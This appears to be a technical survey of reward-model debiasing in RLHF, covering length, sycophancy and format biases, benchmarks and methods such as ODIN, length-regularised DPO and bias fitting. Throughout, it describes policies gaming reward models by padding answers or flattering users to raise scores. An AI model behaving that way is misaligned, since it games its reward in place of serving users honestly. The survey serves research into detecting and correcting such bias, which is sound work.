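# Reward-model debiasing for length, sycophancy and format, and its effect on RLHF

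## Reward models, three biases and the ways of testing for them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. The training needs far more judgements than people could supply, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to judge answers in their place. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Developers then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to produce answers with high scores.

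Reward models tend to score answers too highly when they are long, flatter the user, or are full of headings, lists and bold type. A policy trained on these scores drifts towards such answers. Reward-model debiasing is meant to prevent this by changing the reward model's training data, loss function, architecture or output.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually build a reward model. An annotator, which in some datasets is a language model, sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair. The reward model starts as a copy of a language model. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that has a single output. That output is the score $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt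 $x$.

A formula from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry connects scores to choices. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator would choose the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. With $y^w$ for the chosen answer and $y^l$ for the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry loss over $N$ pairs is

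$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w) - r(x_i,y_i^l)\big)$$

Two answers with equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the size of the gap, whatever produces it.

Training on preference labels can teach a reward model to use surface features such as length. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, for whatever reason. A reward model that registered only which answer was longer could cut its average loss from 0.693 to 0.673 by adding 0.41 to the longer answer's score, because $\sigma(0.41) \approx 0.60$. Real reward models learn much more than length, but they also learn to use length to the extent that it helps predict the labels.

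Once the reward model is ready, developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximise the following objective, given here as Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, write it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)] \,\big]$$

The first term is the reward-model score. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of its starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $\beta$ setting its strength. The reward model is only reliable on answers somewhat like those in its training data, so without the penalty the policy could drift towards strange answers that happen to score well. The penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a bias, but exploiting it still raises the reward-model score.

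Four procedures use preference information to improve answers:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this objective. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a further network, the critic, estimates what score to expect. Answers that beat the estimate become more probable, and the algorithm limits the size of each step.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with those of the rest of the group.
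- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It relies on an identity that follows from the objective above, $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt and so cancels when one subtracts one answer's score from the other's. Developers put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on the preference pairs directly. Any bias in the pairs then passes straight into the policy, with no score in between for anyone to correct.
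- Best-of-N involves no training of the policy at all. It writes N answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward-model score.

### Length, sycophancy and format

A reward model has a length bias if it scores longer answers higher than their content deserves. It is sycophantic if it favours answers that agree with or flatter the user over answers that are accurate and helpful. It has a format bias if it scores answers too highly because they use visual structure such as lists, headings, bold type or emoji. Measuring format bias requires a working definition of format. On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. LMSYS (2024), which published rankings based on these votes, adjusted the rankings for style using the difference in length, the number of headers in markdown (the plain-text notation for formatting) and the number of lists.

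Properties like these often improve a response, so they count as bias features only when the reward model rewards them more than the improvement justifies.

Length is the clearest case. Li and Cheng's group trace the bias to annotation guidelines, which tell annotators to choose the more informative answer, usually the longer one. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, make a similar point about language models that act as judges. They split an answer's win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which does. In their experiments, length affected the judges' verdicts through information mass. Arena, describing the limits of style adjustment in Chatbot Arena, notes that an answer to a reasoning question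 that works through its steps is both longer and better. An adjustment that removes the whole effect of length will therefore also remove some of the benefit of the reasoning.

The same is true of format. Numbered steps make installation instructions easier to follow but add little to a condolence note. When Li and Cheng's group dropped every format-biased pair from a training set, the resulting reward model stopped favouring bold type and lists, but its accuracy on a standard benchmark also fell. Correcting for sycophancy carries a similar risk, because users are often right. If a user correctly remarks that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, a good answer agrees, and a reward model that had learned to mark down all agreement would score that answer too low. Agreement should lower the score only when the user's claim is false, which the reward model can detect only if it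 encodes some of the relevant facts.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 to an answer's score for each token (a word or a piece of one), on top of what the content deserves. An answer that is 250 tokens longer than its rival then gets a bonus of 0.5. If the shorter answer is really better by 0.3, it should win with probability $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.57$. With the bonus, it loses by 0.2, and the reward model assigns a probability of $\sigma(0.2) \approx 0.55$ to the longer answer being better.

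Even when the reward model gives the longer answer only a 0.55 probability of being preferred, best-of-N picks it every time because it keeps whichever answer has the higher score. A policy trained with PPO can do more damage because it isn't limited to two answers. It can keep adding tokens, gaining 0.002 in reward for each, until the added KL penalty exceeds that gain.

Debiasing can also overcorrect. If each extra token in the example did improve the answer, by 0.001 on average, or half of what the reward model adds for it, the right correction would be to halve the length bonus. A method that removes the bonus entirely would underrate the longer answer by 0.25. If the shorter answer is ahead by 0.1 on everything else, it would then win when it should have lost by 0.15. In real data, nobody knows the correct bonus. Some experimenters therefore test with a planted bias, inserting a feature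 they know to be worthless, such as a stock phrase of agreement, into the preference data and checking whether the method removes the resulting bias.

### Tests on fixed pairs

The simplest way to check a reward model is to give it pairs of existing answers and count how often the better one gets the higher score. This fixed-pair test takes little compute and requires no policy training.

RewardBench made this common practice. Lambert and Pyatkin's group assembled 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A fifth section, at half weight, draws on the test sets of older preference datasets. People verified the chosen answers, and many pairs have a checkable reason for the choice, such as a bug in the rejected code. Random guessing would score 50%. The top reward model in their comparison reached 96.9% on chat and 76.8%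 on hard chat, where the rejected answers often look polished but respond to a slightly different question.

RewardBench provides little evidence about how style affects reward models. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, object that benchmarks of this type often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then score well by recognising how strong models write. To remove that shortcut, they used GPT-4o to write both answers in most of their pairs, with a subtle error in the rejected one. They then had GPT-4o produce each answer in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. In the chat section, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the markdown versions average 423.

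Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles, which gives nine comparisons. Normal accuracy is the average over comparisons where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average where the correct answer has the richer style, and hard accuracy is the average where the incorrect answer does. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. When an empty clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics was added to the false sentence, the score rose to 4.66.

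The best reward model in that 2024 comparison, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, had an easy accuracy of 89.0%, a normal accuracy of 74.7% and a hard accuracy of 46.6%, so it did slightly worse than chance when style worked against it. Hard accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of debiasing, because a method that simply taught the reward model to dislike length would also raise hard accuracy. In the same table, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, which suggests a bias towards plain and short answers. It is fairer to check whether the easy and hard figures move closer together without a fall in normal accuracy.

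*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one correct answer against three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, so guessing scores 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. It has no style grid, but one of its six sections, Ties, is relevant to debiasing. Ties uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and the score depends partly on whether the gap in reward between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. Rewarding irrelevant features would widen that spread.

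All these benchmarks count wins, or mostly do, so they can miss a bias that doesn't change which answer wins. If the worse answer in the earlier example were 100 tokens longer instead of 250, the reward model that adds 0.002 per token would give it a bonus of only 0.2. The better answer would still win by 0.1, and the test would record a success. But a policy trained on this reward model could still raise its reward by writing longer answers, so a bias that fixed-pair accuracy misses can matter a good deal in training. Malik's group found that fixed-pair accuracy tracks best-of-N results closely but PPO results only roughly.

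### Tests on what the policy writes

In a policy-level test, experimenters use the reward model for best-of-N sampling or training, then examine the resulting answers. Some of these tests use tasks with right answers, such as school mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and coding problems checked by unit tests. They show whether debiasing has damaged or improved the policy's abilities, but almost nothing about whether its answers are padded or flattering.

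Most experimenters use a strong language model to judge answers to open-ended questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) established the practice. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and each question has a follow-up. For example, a model must write a travel blog post, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. GPT-4, the judge, agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

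Judges are also biased. Zheng's group took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding any information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original one. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded answer as better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. These models are old, and GPT-4 did much better than the other two, but any judge that favors padding is a problem for debiasing research. If the judge and the reward model share this bias, a policy that has learned to pad will win more comparisons, and a policy that has stopped padding may seem to have got worse. A raw win rate therefore means little unless the experimenters also report how long the answers were.

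ArenaHard (Arena-Hard-Auto) is a larger and harder test of the same type. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, had a language model rate them on qualities such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, and kept 500. The judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model such as GPT-4-0314, once in each order, and grades its preference on a five-point scale. Across 20 models, ArenaHard gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for 87.4% of model pairs, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench. Two policies that differ only in their reward model are likely to be close in quality, so a small gain on MT-Bench is weak evidence that one is better. ArenaHard can also be run with a statistical adjustment for length and markdown, and results without it need the same caution as any raw win rate.

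Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, built such an adjustment for length into the benchmark itself. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the answer of the model under test, $m$, with that of a baseline, $b$, and gives the probability that the first is better. The length-controlled version fits a regression to these verdicts:

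$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m)-\mathrm{len}(z_b)}{\mathrm{std}}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general quality of the two models. The middle term is the effect of the length difference between their answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, measured in standard deviations, and the tanh makes this effect level off when the difference is large. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting predictions over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

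To test how easily the score could be gamed, Dubois's group told models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. One GPT-4 model's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Length control also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that they had been winning partly on length.

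The adjustment removes only part of the length effect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a single model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% as the requested length changed. Dubois's group note that one could add other features to the regression, such as the presence of lists, but the standard score controls only for length, so a policy that replaced padding with bullet points could appear debiased.

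None of these benchmarks isolates sycophancy. Experiments on it need their own material, often with a planted bias.

### Four meanings of "generalises"

Papers on debiasing often report that a method generalises, which can mean any of four claims. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

1. The reward model works on new pairs of the same kind, held back from its own training set. This is the least demanding claim, and it can mislead. If annotators chose the longer answer in 60% of the training pairs, they will have done so in about 60% of the held-back pairs as well, and a reward model that has shed its length bias may lose accuracy there for that very reason. There is also little room for improvement: Lambert and Pyatkin's group put the ceiling on some older preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree so often.

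2. The reward model works on preference data from another source, with other annotators, other prompts or other models writing the answers. RewardBench and RM-Bench usually serve as evidence here.

3. The trained policy does better on tasks absent from the RL prompts. Someone might train it with PPO on everyday instructions, then test it on mathematics and code. A gain there is harder to put down to the policy having learned what the reward model likes on one sort of prompt.

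4. The reward model also improves another starting policy. Malik and colleagues give a reason to doubt this by default. They ran PPO with 17 reward models on one starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Reward models built on a different branch of the same model family often failed to improve it, even when they were among the top scorers on the benchmark. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts came from a different distribution than the PPO prompts. Their experiments did not involve debiasing, but a debiased reward model has the same dependence on its base model and its data, and a result from one starting policy may say as much about the match between the two models as about the method.

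## Removing length bias: experiments from 2023 to 2025

Researchers noticed early on that RLHF makes answers longer, but most attributed this to a quirk of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the training gain came from length. They trained reward models and policies from LLaMA-7B, an early open model with 7 billion parameters, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains general questions with human labels. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where upvotes decide which answer counts as better. RLCD contains conversations for which a language model wrote both answers, one after being prompted to be unhelpful. PPO lengthened the average answer on all three, from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

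### How much of PPO's gain was length

Singhal's group sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after PPO. If PPO had taught the policy to write better answers, answers of the same length should have scored higher after training. They did, but often only slightly. Gains within bins accounted for 2.0% of the total rise in reward on WebGPT, 27.2% on RLCD and 53.4% on Stack.

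The WebGPT and Stack figures are rough because few bins held answers from both before and after training. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the shares were 15.1% on WebGPT and 56.5% on Stack. Singhal's group suspect that Stack's share is higher partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length, so PPO had little room to lengthen them.

All of these are shares of the reward-model score, which may differ from quality. The group therefore ran PPO again with the reward model replaced by a formula that ignores content:

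$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens, where $L$ is 156 on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. The judge was AlpacaFarm, which simulates human annotators by querying several OpenAI models. The table gives win rates against the starting model and average answer lengths in tokens.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
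| PPO, learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of 8 samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward model. A judge's preference for long answers can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than the length-only reward did, yet these won only about half the time. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also removed most of the gain on those two datasets. Singhal's group think the penalty made the added length useful because padding by repetition would take the policy far from its starting model, so it had to lengthen its answers with description instead. If so, a method that removes all of the added length may also remove some quality.

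### What helped and what hurt

The group next tried four changes to PPO to keep answers from getting longer: a stronger KL penalty, leaving long answers out of the updates, rescaling the rewards by their running average and spread, and a direct penalty on length. Compared with ordinary PPO, these changes usually shortened the answers but always lowered the reward. The answers were still always longer than the starting model's.

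On WebGPT, reward scaling cut the average output length from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no loss in quality. Its win rate against ordinary PPO was 49% on WebGPT, 46% on Stack and 41% on RLCD. Training with the length penalty succeeded only on RLCD, where the resulting policy won 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

Changing the reward model's data had larger effects, good and bad. In one experiment, the group dropped pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. On Stack, this moved the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy's answers shrank to 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and beat ordinary PPO's answers in 57% of comparisons. But on WebGPT, the balanced data produced a reward model with 52.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62,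 and the policy got worse.

Another change added pairs in which the rejected answer was a good answer to a different prompt. This maintained or improved accuracy on all three datasets and lowered the correlation with length, for example from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT. The policy results were still mixed, with win rates against ordinary PPO of 49% on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 44% on RLCD.

The labels favour longer answers only mildly, so it is odd that the bias is so persistent. Always choosing the longer answer agrees with the label in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Singhal's group tracked the reward model's score gap on each pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, meaning that the reward model had learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually had the higher score, including in pairs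 the reward model got wrong. The group interprets this to mean that a small set of easy pairs, which can be judged by length alone, has an outsized influence on training.

A reward model trained to score harmlessness was an exception. Its scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), and PPO against it did not lengthen answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on what the annotators were judging.

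### A fixed charge for each token

The most direct correction is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\, L(y)$$

Here $L(y)$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ is a constant that the experimenter picks. In the earlier example, where the reward model gave 0.002 too much reward per token, setting $\alpha$ to 0.002 would cancel the bias exactly. If $\alpha$ were 0.003, the policy would gain 0.001 in reward for each useful token it deleted. The right value may also shift during training as the policy starts to write different kinds of answers.

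Singhal's group tied their length penalty to the spread of recent rewards. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tuned a constant $\alpha$ instead. They trained policies from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. At a given answer length, policies trained with the penalty did better than those trained without it, so a fixed penalty can improve quality as well as shorten answers.

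*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reported mixed results from adding a length penalty to iterative DPO, in which a reward model ranks the policy's new answers and DPO trains on the ranking. The answers got shorter, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate and some academic benchmark scores rose, but the ArenaHard score fell. That drop could reflect worse answers or just the judge's bias toward longer ones.

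Later work applies the same idea to models that reason at length before answering. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) subtracts $\alpha L / L_{\max}$ from a reward such as the correctness of the answer, with $\alpha$ kept small so that the penalty does not swamp that reward. The penalty is meant to make reasoning more efficient rather than to correct a length bias, since a reward for correctness does not over-reward length.

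### ODIN: a length head that training discards

Chen and Zhu's group wanted a reward model that needed no penalty afterwards. Where an ordinary reward model has one final linear layer, or head, ODIN has two, which read the same internal features. One produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum:

$$\mathcal{L}^R = -\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y^w) + r^L(x,y^w) - r^Q(x,y^l) - r^L(x,y^l)\big)$$

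This loss alone would let the two heads divide the work in any way at all. A further term pushes length into one head and out of the other:

$$\mathcal{L}^L = \big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score rises linearly with length and the quality score is uncorrelated with length.

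The last term, $\mathcal{L}^O = |W_Q W_L^{\top}|$, pushes the weight vectors of the two heads towards a right angle, so that they use separate directions in the features. Chen and Zhu's group normalise the weights because setting the quality head's weights to zero would otherwise satisfy both extra terms without learning anything. They give each extra term a weight of 1.

When length helps predict the labels, the length head can supply that information, so training puts less pressure on the quality head to use it. After training, the length head is discarded, and reinforcement learning uses only the quality head's reward, $r^Q$.

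The group trained the reward model from Vicuna-7B on 22,065 OpenAssistant comparisons. The final correlation between score and length was −0.03, while validation accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the reward model still had a length bias. When the rejected answer was longer, accuracy rose only from 39.3% to 45.4%, so the model still picked the longer, worse answer more than half the time. When the chosen answer was longer, accuracy was 82.4%. The correlation may not reflect this bias because it is computed over a batch of answers to many different prompts, and can be close to zero even if the reward model favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

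To test the policies, Chen and Zhu's group had GPT-4 compare their answers with Vicuna-7B's on 300 open-ended prompts. The win score was

$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

so 50 means parity with the starting model. They did not rely on a single run of each method. They trained many policies with different settings, plotted each one's win score against its average answer length, and compared the best scores that each method reached at each length. This takes most of the judge's length bias out of the comparison, because the answers being compared are about equally long.

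At answer lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN's best policies had higher win scores than the best ones trained on the ordinary reward model. Vicuna-7B's own answers averaged 220 tokens. The result held with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a critic. The baselines had the advantage of a larger search over settings, including clipped rewards and length penalties. In a separate comparison with matched settings, the length penalty also improved results, but by less than ODIN did.

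Human raters agreed with the judge, though the study was small. Eight college students compared answers of about equal length from ODIN policies and policies trained under a length penalty, on 60 prompts at each of three lengths. They preferred ODIN at all three lengths, and by a wider margin for longer answers. ODIN therefore improved quality at a given length, at least for open-ended chat. Differences on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning were small. For policies averaging 230 tokens, ODIN led by 34.6 to 33.9 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, and by 49.86 to 49.85 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. At 260 tokens, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model was slightly ahead on MMLU and on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

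### Two models instead of two heads

A few months before ODIN, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, had tried to separate length from quality with two whole models, a technique called product of experts. The main expert has 7 billion parameters. The bias-only expert is far smaller, at 560 million, and learns at a higher rate. It also receives its input with random noise added to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The noise blurs the meaning of the text but leaves its length intact. Training combines the two outputs,

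$$\hat r(x,y) = \mathrm{Softmax}\big(\log r_{\text{main}}(x,y) + \log r_{\text{bias}}(x,y)\big)$$

and fits the combination to the preference labels. Where the bias-only expert already predicts a label from length, the main expert has little left to gain from learning the same thing. PPO then uses the main expert alone.

This loss doesn't refer to length, so the method depends on the small, noisy expert learning little besides length. Shen's group varied the size of the models and found that the bias-only expert's accuracy rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion. The 66.7% is higher than the longer-answer rule achieved on any of Singhal's three datasets, so a large bias-only expert probably also learns some content, which the main expert could then lose.

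The group trained three policies on HH, Anthropic's dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. Answers from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, averaged 513 tokens at the start, 689 after ordinary PPO and 586 with the new reward model. The new reward model made less difference for the other two policies, where ordinary PPO had added less length. Their answers averaged 485 and 507 tokens with it, compared with 503 and 513 after ordinary PPO.

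The new Alpaca policy's answers got shorter, and human annotators gave it a win rate of 57.5% against ordinary PPO, counting ties as half, while GPT-4 gave it 59.6%. Shen and colleagues also claim higher reward scores, but their figures are mixed, and four of the five reward models that scored the Alpaca policies on HH prompts rated the new policy slightly lower. The reward model's correlation with length fell only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca and from 0.39 to 0.30 in the most biased case, so much of the bias remained.

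### Length-regularised DPO

DPO also lengthens answers, even though it has no separate reward model to correct. In Singhal's experiments, it raised the average answer length on WebGPT from 100 tokens to 164. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) added a per-token penalty to DPO's loss in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*.

They start from the usual RLHF objective and subtract $\alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Solving for the best policy and rearranging gives the reward as

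$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

This is the ordinary DPO identity with a length term added. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y^w| - |y^l|\big)\Big)$$

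When the chosen answer is longer, the last term accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from that pair. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a length difference of 50 tokens, the length term lowers this weight to $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$ if the chosen answer is longer and raises it to $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$ if it is shorter.

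Park's group trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH and on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers are barely longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH, and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR), but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The regularised version kept answers much closer in length to the starting model's.

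The length penalty barely changed win rates judged by GPT-4 when the KL weight $\beta$ was held fixed. They rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR, and neither change was statistically significant. At equal length, the regularised policies did clearly better, by close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR. An ordinary DPO policy could match their length only with a high $\beta$, which kept it near its starting model and limited what it could learn. The penalty therefore mainly allowed more training without the usual lengthening.

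They also looked for the source of the extra length by treating the trained policy's log-ratio as a reward. On answers from the preference data, this implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, so a test on fixed pairs from that data would have missed the length bias. On the policy's own answers, length explained 30 to 46% of the implicit reward's variance, and the bias appeared even in the regularised policies.

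These experiments used one model size and two small datasets. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) later described another change to DPO, which separates the part of an answer's likelihood that reflects wordiness. It reported better performance with answers 10 to 40% shorter.

### Fitting a curve to the bias

A fixed charge per token assumes that the thousandth token earns the same undeserved bonus as the tenth. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, drop this assumption and learn the shape of the bias from the reward model itself. Their method has three stages:

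1. They train an ordinary reward model and leave its length bias in place.
2. They train a small network $f$ that receives only the answer's length and learns to produce an output that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward.
3. They continue training the reward model on the Bradley-Terry loss plus $|\rho(r, f(\mathrm{len}))|$, which pushes the reward to be uncorrelated with the fitted curve. Every eight steps, training switches between the reward model and $f$, so that the curve can follow the bias as it changes.

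The curve rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places dipped. A fixed penalty per token that suited short answers would therefore have been too heavy for long ones.

Zhao's group used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, and a subset of the HH data. On Qwen, overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%, but it depended much less on which answer was longer. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% when the chosen answer was longer and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% when the rejected answer was longer. ODIN, trained on the same data, scored 78.6% and 59.5% in these two cases, respectively.

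The group used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers and to relabel 8,000 existing preference pairs for DPO. The Qwen results below are length-controlled win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval, with average lengths in tokens.

| Reward model | Best-of-8 | Length | DPO | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 148 | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed length penalty | 69.2% | 144 | 57.7% | 227 |
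| ODIN | 71.4% | 115 | 58.9% | 244 |
| Bias fitting | 72.6% | 125 | 62.2% | 174 |

Bias fitting also had the highest win rates on Gemma, with 66.7% against 63.5% for ODIN in best-of-8, and 59.5% against 58.0% after DPO. These win rates adjust for length, so quality seems to have risen while answers got shorter. The DPO policies also scored higher on MT-Bench, where Qwen reached 4.82 with bias fitting and 4.53 with ODIN.

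But no policy in these experiments was trained on reward-model scores of its own new answers. The group avoided PPO because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to settings, so it is still unknown how well the fitted curve works when PPO optimizes against it.

### Questions that need long answers

ODIN and bias fitting are both designed to bring the correlation between reward and length to zero. Zhao and colleagues themselves doubt that zero is the right target, because people often want detail and sometimes ask for it. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) make this their main objection to earlier methods in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*. They argue that someone who writes "Explain to me like I'm five" probably wants a fairly full explanation, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy without any pepper in it wants a direct answer. A reward model that ignores length on both prompts will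 misjudge answers to the first.

Their alternative, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads and its correlation and orthogonality terms. It then adds a third head, which looks only at the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + p(x)\, r^L(x,y)$$

If $p(x)$ is near zero, length has almost no effect on the score. A larger $p(x)$ restores some of the reward for length. Reinforcement learning uses this whole expression, whereas ODIN would keep only $r^Q$.

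Bu's group trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT, then used each to train a Vicuna-7B policy with PPO. The starting policy's answers averaged 198 tokens. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, longer answer chosen | Errors, shorter answer chosen | Policy's length | Win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
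| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | n/a |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25 / 30 / 45 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28 / 41 / 31 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37 / 35 / 28 |

The policy trained on balanced data overcorrected. Its answers were much shorter than the starting model's and lost far more often than they won. On this dataset, ODIN cut 55 tokens from the ordinary policy's average length and won about as often as it lost. ALBM cut 33 tokens and won more often than it lost. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain that result, because ALBM's answers were shorter. However, the margin is modest, and Bu et al. report no error bars.

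The two error columns are weaker evidence than they look. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if the annotator chose the longer answer and "length-neutral" if the annotator chose the shorter one, regardless of what the question needed. If an annotator wrongly chose a padded answer to a simple question, the pair would count as length-sensitive, and a reward model that made the same mistake would get credit for it.

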